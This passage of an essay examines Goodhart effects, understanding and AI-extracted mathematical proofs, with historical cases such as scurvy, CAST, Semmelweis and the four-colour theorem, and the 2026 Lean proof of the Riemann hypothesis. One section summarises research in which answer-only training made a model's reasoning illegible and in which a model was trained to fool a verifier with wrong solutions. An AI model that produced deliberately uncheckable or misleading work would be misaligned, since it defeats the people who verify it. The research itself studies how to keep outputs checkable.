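Suppose understanding and error both follow normal distributions, as people's heights roughly do. Very large errors are then extremely rare. The correlation between impressiveness and understanding shrinks as selection becomes stricter, but so slowly that choosing the most impressive solutions remains a reasonable way to find the best-understood ones. Errors may instead follow a power law, as large fortunes do, so that a few are enormous. If errors have a thicker tail than understanding, meaning that extreme values are more common, the correlation at the top turns negative, and the most impressive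 solutions tend to come with less understanding than those just below them. If understanding has the thicker tail, impressiveness remains an excellent measure of it however strict the selection is.

A small calculation shows how the correlation can become negative. Suppose that only solutions scoring at least 100 get noticed. One solution has 10 points of understanding, so it needs an error of at least 90. Another has none and needs an error of at least 100. Under a power law, the higher the minimum an error must exceed, the further it tends to exceed it. If errors average one and a half times the minimum, the first solution will have an average error of 135 and an average score of 145, while the second will have an average score of 150. Among the solutions that get noticed, the one that nobody understands therefore scores higher on average.

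When errors have thick tails, even a very good measure may be too inaccurate for strict selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that if the goal and the measure have an overall correlation of 0.9, selecting less than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

It is hard to say which case applies to research. When people found proofs by hand, the error had a rough limit, because whoever found a spectacular proof nearly always understood much of it. With a solution-extraction tool, a result can be as important as the Riemann hypothesis and come with almost no understanding at first, so the tools probably make large errors more common. But a few ideas in the history of mathematics have been worth more than thousands of others, which suggests that the goal has a thick tail too.

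In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue that no one can determine the tails in advance for general-purpose AI, because no one can write down the true goal mathematically. The same is true of understanding. Thick tails are not inevitable, though. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) measured the errors of reward models, the programs that score an AI system's output during training, and found them consistent with light tails.

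El-Mhamdi and Hoang also assume, in most of their theorems, that the error is independent of the goal. This is doubtful for extracted solutions, whose appearance is most misleading when no one understands them. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption and find that the result depends on how the error is related to the goal as well as on the tails. In one of their cases, where large errors occur with low values of the goal, stricter selection drives the goal towards zero, and faster when the error has the lighter tail.

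### When more answers mean less understanding

The theorems about tails describe what happens when someone picks the most impressive results from a given collection, while displacement concerns how much understanding the collection contains in the first place. An invented example shows when that amount rises or falls.

Suppose the researchers in a field solve 20 problems a year by hand, and 80% of the solutions yield a reusable method, which makes 16 methods a year. AI tools then add 480 extracted solutions a year, of which only 10% yield a method. The share of solutions that yield a method falls from 80% to 12.8%, but the number of methods rises to 64. If the researchers instead stop solving problems by hand, and only 2% of the extracted solutions yield a method, the number falls to 9.6.

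| | Solved by hand | Extracted | Share yielding a method | Methods a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tools | 20 | 0 | 80% | 16 |
| Tools added to work by hand | 20 | 480 | 12.8% | 64 |
| Tools replace work by hand | 0 | 480 | 2% | 9.6 |

The share falls in both cases, but displacement occurs only in the second.

More generally, let H be the number of problems that researchers would have solved by hand without the tools, and H′ the number that they still solve by hand. Let p be the share of these that yield a method. If the tools add E extracted solutions, of which a share q yield a method, displacement occurs when

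qE < p(H − H′)

The total number of methods falls only if researchers extract fewer methods from the solutions than they lose by solving fewer problems themselves. If they stop solving problems by hand altogether, they break even in the example by extracting 16 methods from 480 solutions, or one in thirty. If they extract a method from 2% of the solutions and solve half as many problems by hand, they end up with 17.6 methods, more than they started with. At that rate, they would have to give up more than 12 of their 20 problems before the total fell below 16.

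These numbers probably depend on one another. Tao told Patel that mathematicians use problems to build intuition and train people, and that getting answers right away may inhibit this. If the people who can turn a raw solution into a method learned to do so by solving problems, q will fall some years after H′ does. This is one way the yield could drop from 10% to 2%. The example also treats all methods as equal, although one as important as Kummer's ideal numbers could be worth more than the other 63.

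It also leaves out the limit on how many solutions people can digest in a year, and a solution yields a method only after someone has digested it. Suppose the limit is 100 and every solution takes the same effort. If the researchers begin with the 20 they solved by hand, they get 16 methods from these and 8 from the 80 extracted solutions they have time for, or 24 in all. They would still get 24 if they extracted 4,800 solutions instead of 480.

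The outcome is worse if they cannot tell which solutions are worth their time. If they choose 100 of the 500 at random, they can expect 12.8 methods, fewer than the 16 they had before the tools arrived. No one has stopped solving problems by hand, and every extracted solution is correct. Displacement has occurred anyway, because the useful solutions are hard to find among the rest. With a limit K on digestion, the condition becomes

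pA + qB < pH, where A + B ≤ K

Here A and B are the numbers of hand-solved and extracted solutions that people digest. In the example, random choice leads to displacement whenever K is below 125.

Random choice is a pessimistic assumption, since people who solve problems by hand have already digested their own work and will tell their colleagues about it. But Tao thinks that without changes in policy and culture, AI-generated proofs will pile up at every stage, faster than people can verify them, write them up readably, referee them and work them into definitive form. He calls this "proof indigestion". AI systems could raise the limit by helping people read proofs or choose among them, or lower it by producing solutions that are harder to read.

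### Training a model only for correct answers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested something close to this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), using models that are now long obsolete. They took a model from the GPT-4 family that had learned from human-written mathematics and trained it on grade-school word problems. In one version of the training, they rewarded it only for reaching the correct final answer.

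The model became much better at the problems. Its solutions also grew longer, because it began to solve each problem in several ways. Late in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct.

Kirchner and colleagues then showed solutions from different points in the training to human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge whether each one was correct. The contractors could reliably tell correct solutions from incorrect ones among those the model wrote before the training. They were noticeably slower and less accurate with the trained model's solutions, especially on problems that the model itself could not reliably solve. The whole study, which also covered other kinds of training, involved 75 contractors and 15,983 judgements.

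The experiment isolates a mechanism that is hard to observe in a research community. The model at first wrote readable solutions because it had learned from people who wrote them. Once the reward depended only on the answer, nothing kept the solutions readable, and they became less so. Clear reasoning had accompanied correct answers for historical reasons, and optimizing harder for correct answers was enough to separate the two.

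The evidence is also limited because judging a solution in 45 seconds is a different task from learning from it over a week, and the problems were easy and all of one type. The team acknowledge that they could have stopped training earlier, with a model that was less accurate but easier to follow.

As a remedy, they also trained a small model to recognise correct solutions, and rewarded the larger model for correct solutions that the small one accepted. In a second role, the larger model tried to fool the small one with wrong solutions, so that the small one would learn to look for mistakes. People found the resulting correct solutions as easy to judge as those from before the training. But the larger model solved fewer problems than one trained only for correct answers, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

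Later tests had more mixed results. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) collected 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 openly available models. They gave the beginning of each chain to much weaker models and recorded how often those models then reached the right answer. The reasoning of more accurate models tended to help slightly less, with a correlation of −0.39, and the most accurate model ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness. But the models ranked third and fourth for accuracy came first and third for helpfulness, so a strong model's reasoning is not always hard to use. The readers were machines, and they tended to benefit from long, repetitive reasoning that a person might find tiresome.

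Research-level proofs may have a related problem. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compares how far back human and AI proofs reach for the results they rely on. The average distance by its measure was 111.2 for AI proofs and 86.3 for human ones, because the AI proofs tended to rebuild arguments from the foundations where a person would cite a familiar shortcut. The researchers expect this to make the AI proofs harder to read, based on earlier work on machine-generated proofs, but they did not test this with readers. They add that mathematicians who know about this tendency can learn to anticipate it.

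The legibility tax may also be avoidable. Kirchner and colleagues suggested letting one model find the answer in whatever way works best and training a second to turn the solution into one people can follow. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes such a system, in which a translator model rewrites a fixed solution to make it easier to check. The solutions appeared clearer and the system's accuracy did not fall, but the researchers have not yet tested the translations on people.

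## Results that science accepted before it understood them

Long before anyone built machines to supply answers, doctors, sailors and mathematicians relied on answers they could not explain. This did serious harm in some cases and almost none in others.

### Forecasts and debts

Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from patterns in their records, such as the repetition of eclipses after 223 lunar months, or a little over 18 years. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin and the historian June Goodfield argue in *The Fabric of the Heavens*, discussed by Science 2.0, that the Babylonians made excellent predictions without being able to explain why they worked. The Greeks were preoccupied with explanation, and for a long time their predictions were rather poor. Eudoxus, the leading Greek astronomer of the fourth century BC, wanted geometrical models from which he could derive the movements of the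 planets. According to a British Academy article, astronomers had no fully quantitative model of this kind until Ptolemy, some five centuries later.

Toulmin saw forecasting and understanding as separate achievements, and thought people could have either without the other. An explanation in his sense can be false, since the Greek models he counted as explanations put the Earth at the centre.

In *Intellectual Debt*, Zittrain, a law professor at Harvard, examines the drawbacks of having predictions without explanations. He says that people take on intellectual debt when they find out what works before they know why. His main example is drugs. Companies have long tested new substances on mice by trial and error and developed whatever helped, and the mechanism of modafinil, which keeps people awake, is unknown according to its own leaflet. Chemists made aspirin in 1897, and Zittrain dates its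 explanation to 1995. An explanation can come in stages, though. The pharmacologist John Vane had already shown in 1971 that aspirin stops the body from making prostaglandins, which contribute to pain, and later work showed how it blocks the enzyme that makes them.

Zittrain thinks intellectual debt is often worth taking on, and that only a pedant would refuse a life-saving drug because nobody knew how it worked. But people who don't know why something works will struggle to predict how it will behave in unusual situations. Debts also interact, since a new drug with an unknown mechanism might react badly with any other drug. Ten drugs make 45 pairs to test, and a hundred make 4,950. He worries most that funders and companies will be satisfied with answers and that academics will then stop looking for theories, which would displace understanding. He thinks a theory gives people early warning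 because they notice when events no longer agree with it.

### How the navy lost a cure

In May 1747 James Lind, the surgeon of HMS *Salisbury*, divided twelve sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different remedy. One pair ate two oranges and a lemon a day. After six days one of these men was fit for duty, and the other was soon well enough to nurse the rest. Chick recounts in *Early Investigations of Scurvy and the Antiscorbutic Vitamin* that the Royal Navy did not issue lemon juice regularly until 1795. The juice then sharply reduced scurvy. The naval hospital at Haslar admitted 1,457 scurvy patients in 1780 and two between 1806 and 1810.

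Nobody knew what in the juice prevented the disease. Many people thought it was the acid, but Lind's trial was already evidence against this. He had given one pair vinegar and another dilute sulphuric acid, and neither had recovered like the pair given fruit.

Around 1860 the Admiralty replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Idle Words (2010), a popular essay about scurvy and polar exploration, attributes this mainly to a preference for British plantations. The change also looked safe, because people used "lemon" and "lime" loosely for either fruit, and anyone who believed that acid prevented scurvy would have expected the more acidic limes to work better. Before reaching the sailors, the juice sat for long periods in open tanks and passed through copper pipes, and air and copper both destroy vitamin C.

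Nobody noticed the problem for about 15 years, because a person can live on a deficient diet for four to eight months before showing symptoms, and steamships now rarely kept sailors from fresh food for that long. Then in 1875 George Nares led an expedition towards the North Pole with plenty of lime juice, and scurvy crippled it. An Admiralty commission could not work out why. The outbreak was especially puzzling because the crew of the *Investigator*, which left for the Arctic in 1850, had stayed almost free of scurvy through two years of hardship.

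Doctors began to doubt the old cure. On an expedition to Franz Josef Land in the 1890s, a sledging party without lime juice stayed healthy on fresh bear meat, while men on the ship got scurvy despite taking lime juice every day with their tinned and salted meat. This suggested that tainted meat caused scurvy. *The Lime-Juice Ration* (1900), a medical editorial, raises the possibility that the juice may have been a mere fetish. It describes an experiment in which monkeys stayed well on meat from a freshly opened tin but developed scurvy on meat from a tin that had stood open for days. Some of the sick monkeys had also received a daily apple or banana, which seemed to count against the value of fruit, though both contain much less vitamin C than lemons. The editorial's writer warns against settling the matter with two or three dozen experiments.

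Almroth Wright, a professor at the army hospital at Netley, blamed scurvy on too much mineral acid in the diet and recommended sodium lactate, according to *Scurvy among the Troops* (1900). A few generations earlier, some doctors had credited acid with curing the disease.

Robert Falcon Scott provisioned his Antarctic expeditions on the theory that tainted meat caused scurvy. On the first, his medical staff examined every tin for spoilage, but his men still got scurvy. He then switched to fresh seal meat, but he had to boil it repeatedly to make it light enough for the sledge journeys. According to Idle Words, this would have destroyed its vitamin C. Chick had little doubt that Scott and his companions had scurvy when they died on the way back from the South Pole in 1912.

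By then, researchers had begun to find the explanation. In 1907 the Norwegian researchers Axel Holst and Theodor Frölich produced a disease like scurvy in guinea pigs by feeding them only cereals, and found that fresh cabbage or fruit juice prevented and cured it. During the First World War, Chick and her colleagues at the Lister Institute in London used the same method to compare foods. *The relative content of antiscorbutic principle in limes and lemons* (1918) reports that fresh lime juice was about a quarter as potent as fresh lemon juice and that preserved lime juice was useless. A search of the Admiralty's records also solved the puzzle of the two expeditions by showing that the *Investigator* had carried lemon juice and Nares's ships had carried lime juice. Chemists isolated vitamin C in 1932.

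Scurvy affected babies as well as sailors and explorers. In the late 19th century, people began heating cow's milk to protect babies from infection, and the more thoroughly they heated it, the more babies developed the disease.

If the Admiralty had had only Lind's result and no theory, it might have repeated his trial with limes before changing the ration. The belief that acid cured scurvy made another trial seem unnecessary.

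### A steadier heartbeat and more deaths

People who have had a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, in which a ventricle contracts before it has filled with blood. Those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. An extra beat can set off ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that kills within minutes, so in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppressed these beats, believing this would prevent deaths.

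The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) began in 1987 to find out whether the drugs saved lives. The researchers first tried encainide, flecainide and moricizine on each patient. In 75% of patients, one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats, and the researchers randomly assigned only these patients to keep taking that drug or get a placebo.

In 1989, researchers had to stop giving encainide and flecainide to patients in a clinical trial. The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) states that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on these drugs had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. The final count, given in NEJM Journal Watch, was 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs (432 on encainide and 323 on flecainide) and 26 among 743 on placebo, or about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity* reports that the researchers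 also ended a second trial early because of deaths among patients taking moricizine.

This is an example of the causal Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe. Counting extra heartbeats helped doctors identify the patients in danger, but reducing the number of extra beats did not make those patients safer.

CAST is a difficult case for the view that explanations protect people, because the doctors knew of a mechanism by which extra heartbeats could kill, and they trusted it. The philosopher Jeremy Howick concludes that doctors should rely more on randomised trials and less on reasoning about mechanisms, which can be fatal when they understand the mechanism poorly. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann, 2021) contrasts his view with the philosopher Bennett Holman's, which puts much of the blame on the drug companies.

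Holman points out that experts disagreed at the time. Bernard Lown, a cardiologist who promoted the idea that extra beats lead to sudden death, warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment for them. But the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the drug companies held a conference to decide what evidence a new drug would need for approval. Joel Morganroth, the cardiologist who led the expert panel, had company support and, by Holman's account, repeatedly prevented critical discussion. The FDA then accepted suppression of the beats as sufficient evidence, so companies did not have to show that their drugs kept patients alive. If Holman is right, the doctors' misplaced confidence came partly from the drug companies, and CAST also involved an adversarial Goodhart effect. Either way, Howick's remedy of counting deaths before doctors prescribed the drugs widely would have avoided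 the disaster.

When the CAST researchers published their final results in 1991, they still did not know why the drugs killed patients. Doctors later attributed the deaths to scars in the heart muscle and areas that still had a poor blood supply. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* argues that guidelines then became too cautious, advising against flecainide and related drugs for patients with any kind of structural heart disease, including kinds that CAST had not studied. The trial had shown that the drugs were harmful, but doctors needed to know why in order to judge which other patients were at risk.

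### Anaesthesia without an agreed mechanism

William Morton demonstrated surgery under ether in 1846. More than 300 million patients a year now receive a general anaesthetic, according to *Windows to Consciousness*, and researchers still do not agree on how such different chemicals all produce unconsciousness.

Around 1900 Hans Horst Meyer and Charles Ernest Overton found that anaesthetics tend to be more potent the more readily they dissolve in fat, and inferred that the drugs work by disturbing the fatty membranes of nerve cells. In 1984 Nicholas Franks and Bill Lieb found the same correlation with a fat-free firefly protein, which suggested that the drugs bind to proteins instead. The same correlation thus fitted two different theories. *Touch, light, wounding*, a review of what anaesthetics do to plants, describes this history.

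Researchers have since found that many anaesthetics act on the GABA-A receptor, a protein through which nerve cells inhibit one another, but ketamine acts on a different receptor. Propofol is a standard example of a drug that works through GABA. Yet *Are “GABAergic” Agents Really So Selective for GABA?* reports laboratory measurements in which propofol was more potent at two other targets than at the most common form of the GABA-A receptor. The old theory also survives, and Perkins-McVey (2026) calls it the most influential account apart from those based on proteins in *The short (and messy) life of the protagon theory of anaesthesia*.

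Not knowing how anaesthetics work has done little harm compared with the benefit of painless surgery. Anaesthetists watch each patient from minute to minute and adjust the dose, and what they observe is close to what they care about, which is whether the patient is unconscious, breathing and able to wake up. Chloroform did kill some early patients, and in 1960 doctors described a family whose members had died under anaesthesia from what later proved to be an inherited reaction, malignant hyperthermia. But an anaesthetist was usually there to see that something was wrong.

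An anaesthetist can see at once that a child's blood pressure has dropped, but watching the patient is much less useful for detecting effects that appear years later, such as difficulty at school at the age of ten. Researchers have long debated whether anaesthetics damage or protect a young child's developing brain, and *Therapeutic Values of General Anesthetics* describes conflicting studies of both effects. It adds that no one is sure which of the drugs' molecular targets matter for clinical anaesthesia or for protecting the brain.

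### Semmelweis and the demand for a reason

People can also do harm by refusing to act on a result until they accept an explanation for it. In the 1840s, Vienna's maternity hospital had two clinics and assigned women to them mostly on alternate days. Doctors and medical students, who also dissected corpses, staffed the First Clinic, and midwives staffed the Second. Many more women died of childbed fever in the First. After the pathologist Jacob Kolletschka died from a finger cut he received during an autopsy, Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that the findings from his body resembled those from women who had died of the fever. He concluded that doctors were carrying matter from corpses on their hands, and in June 1847 he had them wash their hands in a chlorine solution.

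In the first five months of that year, 120 of the 1,534 women who gave birth in the First Clinic died, or 7.8%. The rate fell to 3.04% over the last seven months and to 1.27% in 1848, slightly below the rate in the midwives' clinic. These figures come from Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025), in *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*.

Most of Semmelweis's colleagues were not convinced. He had an explanation, but he could not show them what the harmful matter was, and his idea conflicted with their existing theories. A professor in Copenhagen objected that the tiny amount of matter under a doctor's nails could not kill anyone, and that the drop in deaths might be chance. *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)* recounts that the American obstetrician Charles Meigs rejected contagion because he could not see why it would affect only women who were pregnant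 or had just given birth. Kolletschka's death was good evidence against that objection. Doctors also had a personal reason to resist, since anyone who accepted the result had to accept that he had probably killed patients. The first published figures also made the case look weaker than it was, because an error in the number of births for February 1847 had turned the earlier death rate of 7.8% into 5.6%.

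Lynøe and colleagues think Semmelweis would have done better to leave out his theory and present handwashing as a black box, supported only by the numbers. Many doctors did adopt the washing while rejecting the reason for it. Around 1870, the surgeon Joseph Lister won quick acceptance for a machine that sprayed antiseptic into the air above a wound. His method fitted the popular theory that bad air causes disease, and it did not imply that surgeons' hands were to blame, although Louis Pasteur had also published his work on germs by then. But in Vienna, Semmelweis's successors rejected his reasoning, and their staff washed half-heartedly. In 1854, 9.1% of the mothers in the First Clinic died, about seven times the rate of 1848.

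But Semmelweis needed a theory to get the death rate down to 1.27%. At first he blamed only corpses, so his staff washed when they entered the clinic but not between patients. Then they examined a woman with an infected cancer of the womb, and women they examined after her developed the fever and died. Because his theory did not allow for these deaths, he could tell it was incomplete, as Zittrain would expect. He widened it to include decaying matter from living patients, and his staff began to wash after every examination. Someone who knew only the rule "wash when you come in" would have had no obvious reason to extend it.

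### The four-colour theorem

Mathematics is a different kind of test, because a correct proof can't stop working as the lime juice did. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that mathematicians could follow, and they accepted it for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found a mistake in it.

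Kempe's strategy was sound, and Appel and Haken completed it in 1976. The strategy is to assume that some maps need five colours and to consider one with as few countries as possible. Any map with fewer countries then needs at most four colours. If this smallest map had a country with three neighbours, you could shrink that country to a point, colour the rest with four colours, and put it back. Its neighbours would use at most three colours, leaving a fourth for the country itself, so the map would not need five. The smallest map therefore cannot contain such a country. Mathematicians call any arrangement they can rule out in this way reducible.

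Every map must contain a country with five or fewer neighbours, so Kempe only had to show that all these cases were reducible. His argument worked for up to four neighbours but was wrong for five. Appel and Haken replaced that last case with a list of nearly 1,500 larger arrangements. They had to show that every remaining map contained at least one of these arrangements and that each arrangement was reducible.

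First, every map that might be a smallest counterexample had to contain at least one arrangement on the list. They gave each country a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. If three countries meet at every corner and the surrounding sea counts as a country, the charges always add up to 12, so some must be positive. They then moved charge between countries using more than 300 rules, and showed that wherever positive charge remained, one of the listed arrangements had to be nearby.

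Second, every arrangement on the list had to be reducible. For each one, a computer went through the colourings of the surrounding ring of countries and checked that a colouring of the rest of the map could always be extended inwards, if necessary after swapping two colours along a chain of countries. A ring of 14 countries has 199,291 essentially different colourings, and the whole computation took more than a thousand hours.

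The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in 1979 that no mathematician could survey Appel and Haken's proof, meaning read it through and see that it was right. In his view, people believed the theorem partly because of a computer experiment, so either Appel and Haken had not proved it or the meaning of "proof" had changed. He imagined a community of Martian mathematicians who trusted a genius called Simon so completely that they accepted "Simon says" as a step in a proof. Paul Teller, another philosopher, replied in 1980 that people need to survey a proof to check it, but that surveyability is not part of what a proof is.

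Later work largely resolved the practical side of Tymoczko's worry. Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the original proof, gave up, and in 1997 published their own, which used 633 arrangements and 32 rules and still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the theorem, including the computations, in Coq, a proof checker similar to Lean. Mathematicians could now be more certain of the theorem than of most theorems they prove by hand, but they still had a long list of cases instead of a reason why it was true. Thurston thought the lack of a reason had bothered them all along.

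Mathematicians could still use the four-colour theorem knowing only that it was true. In 1993 Robertson, Seymour and Thomas used it to prove a case of Hadwiger's conjecture, which broadly generalises the theorem. They showed that deleting a single point from a smallest counterexample would leave a network that can be drawn flat. By the theorem, four colours are enough for that network, and the deleted point can take a fifth.

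### The Kepler conjecture

The Kepler conjecture, which dates from 1611, states that equal spheres cannot be packed more densely than grocers stack oranges, in pyramids that fill about 74% of the space. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, part of which was by his student Samuel Ferguson. They reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 types that might be denser, then used a computer to rule these out by solving about 100,000 optimisation problems. The proof came to some 250 pages of text and 3 gigabytes of programs and data.

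The *Annals of Mathematics* gave Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture to a panel of twelve referees. In 2003, after several years of work, they reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not check all the computations. An editor told Hales that the referees had run out of energy. They had found no fatal error and did not object in principle to the use of computers. The journal published the proof in 2005, with the referees' doubt unresolved.

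Hales started a project to turn his argument for the Kepler conjecture into a formal proof, which he and his collaborators completed in 2014. He reorganised much of the argument, using a simpler way of dividing up space that Christian Marchal had found. The project made the argument somewhat easier to understand, as well as confirming that it was correct, because Hales had to find a version that people could manage to formalise.

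Hales's proof seems to have been less useful for other sphere-packing problems. Maryna Viazovska solved the eight-dimensional version in 2016 in only 23 pages, using number theory and earlier bounds from Fourier analysis rather than Hales's lists of cases. Within days, she and four colleagues had extended her method to 24 dimensions.

Both computer proofs were less opaque than Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis was when it appeared in November 2026. Appel, Haken and Hales had designed their strategies themselves and could explain them, although nobody could follow the execution in full.

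### When a missing explanation does harm

Zittrain's comparison with debt fits anaesthesia well, because anaesthetists know they lack an explanation and take precautions. It fits the navy less well, because the Admiralty did not think it lacked one. Many people already believed that acid explained the cure, just as doctors in the 1980s believed they knew why suppressing extra heartbeats would save lives. In both cases, the worst decisions came from people who trusted a false explanation enough to skip a test. Toulmin's Greeks, with their satisfying but mistaken models, are as much a warning here as his Babylonians, and Trout's warning about the feeling of understanding also applies to both cases.

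Harm was more likely to last when people could not see the outcome they cared about. An anaesthetist sees it within minutes, and Semmelweis could count deaths every month. But once steamships made voyages too short for scurvy to develop, the navy could not tell an ineffective juice from an effective one. In the 1980s a doctor could see on a recording that a patient's extra heartbeats had gone. But a doctor with twenty such patients would have seen only about one additional death in ten months, among people already at risk of dying, and would probably not have found it unusual.

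It also mattered whether people kept using the same thing in the same way. The juice and babies' milk both changed, whereas a theorem stays true. The main danger for the two mathematical results was that the proofs might be wrong, and formal checking dealt with that. Mathematicians may still have lost methods for the next problem, but this is hard to measure because nobody can count the ideas that a better proof would have given them.

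This suggests that people who use an answer no one can explain should keep measuring the outcome they care about, and test again whenever something changes. The navy could have done this when it bought limes. But even deciding when to repeat a test takes some understanding, and without knowing about vitamin C, nobody had much reason to think that a copper pipe mattered.

These cases give less support to Zittrain's fear that people will stop looking for explanations. Physiologists kept studying anaesthetics, and graph theorists kept simplifying the four-colour proof. But these were single, famous puzzles, and researchers had decades to work on each. Their persistence is weak evidence about what people would do with thousands of new answers a year.

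Six cases also can't show how often unexplained results do harm. Historians remember the lime juice because it failed, and they have little to write about a remedy that worked for unknown reasons and never caused trouble. To estimate the rate, someone could take all the drugs that regulators approved in a given decade, sort them by whether doctors thought they knew how each one worked, and count the later withdrawals in each group. Encainide and flecainide would go in the group that doctors thought they understood.

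## Machine-made proofs that no one yet understands

Appel, Haken and Hales planned their own proofs and used computers to carry out the plans. Alpöge planned only part of his proof of the Riemann hypothesis and followed Claude for much of the rest. When he released the proof, he could not write it in a form that other mathematicians could read.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for any number s greater than 1 is the infinite sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … Riemann extended the function to complex numbers and found that the points where it equals zero control how the primes are spaced. He conjectured that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, all these zeros lie on the line where the real part of s is ½. If he was right, the standard estimate of the number of primes below x is never off by much more than the square root of x. For example, there are about 37.6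 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis limits the error to about 1.1 million.

### How Alpöge and Claude found the proof

*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the announcement at length, including its description of the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov had worked on a version of the problem that uses polynomials in place of whole numbers. That version, which mathematicians solved long ago, reduces to showing that certain equations have few solutions.

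His argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a zero of a polynomial is repeated. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, counting repeats. If you can build one that has a zero of multiplicity ten at every solution you want to count, there are at most ten solutions. A higher multiplicity for the same degree gives a stronger bound.

You can detect a repeated zero of a polynomial by taking derivatives, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number. Alpöge had been trying to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided the work towards a real case that resembled that setting. There he and Claude examined theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function used in number theory into another. They chained the lifts together so that each would imitate one unit of multiplicity. For a sum over primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of length √X.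 Alpöge expected that suggestion alone to astonish other mathematicians. He writes that there were tens of similar moments and that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

His timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a result on a "Stepanov determinant", and ends on 16 November with a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which covers a larger family of functions than the original hypothesis. One company's model therefore seems to have produced an answer that helped a mathematician at another company within six weeks. Extracted solutions can evidently yield methods, at least when an expert looks for them.

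Alpöge did more than extract an answer. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly dispatch on mathematics and AI, notes that the proof seems to have required his expertise, unlike other recent results by AI. But his account of the argument has not helped other experts much. One told the magazine that it "reads like it was written by an insane person" and that only the Lean code made it worth taking seriously. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that on a very early look the proof appears to draw on the full power of the Langlands program, a web of connections between number theory and the study of symmetry.

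### Seventeen million lines and four checks

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code and no paper. He said that a written version was more than 250,000 pages long and that it would be inappropriate to post unreadable "slop". Three days later he said the page count had been a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. Alpöge admitted that most of the Lean version was probably unnecessary, and that he had let it grow as long as possible because he could not produce anything readable anyway.

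He was right. On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, and Rubinstein found that it passed every check. Someone who read 500 lines a day would need 93 years for the original and five months for the new version. The original's length of 17 million lines was therefore a poor guide to how hard the ideas are. Sernau's group also posted an edition of about 300,000 lines that they call readable, so the shortest version is apparently not the easiest to follow.

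Bessis had imagined a Lean proof like this in April 2026. Mathematicians now had to decide whether to believe one before they could read it. Eight days before the release, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any such proof. On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the answers.

1. Does the formal statement mean what people think it means? Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and in number theory had vetted.
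2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement? The author of a large library could redefine a key term so that a hard statement becomes trivial. Volunteers therefore put the statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matches it.
4. Is the proof valid? Lean's kernel and several checkers by other programmers accepted it. They worked on an exported copy, so that no malicious code in the original files could interfere.

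*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records Sutherland's own checks from the day of the release. One independent checker accepted the whole proof in less than 28 minutes. Sutherland also confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so they rest on no extra assumptions. By contrast, the twelve referees of Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture were still only 99% certain after years of work.

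Someone who knows the answers to all four questions still can't say which files contain the new ideas, or why a chain of theta lifts has anything to do with prime numbers. This is what Buzzard meant when he said that we do not yet know why the theorem is true. Within hours, others had begun to look for the reason, and *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, a reading map, already divided the argument into fourteen components.

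### Hundreds of answers from single prompts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 is closer to pure solution extraction. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. Quanta counted 377 results, according to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026). *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, a result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

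The model attempted about 4,000 problems and got a publishable result on 372, or roughly one in eleven. By OpenAI's classification, it fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Most of the results are general proofs, and 78 are counterexamples. Leech and colleagues found a complete Lean proof for 42% of the results. Within four days OpenAI withdrew three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level.

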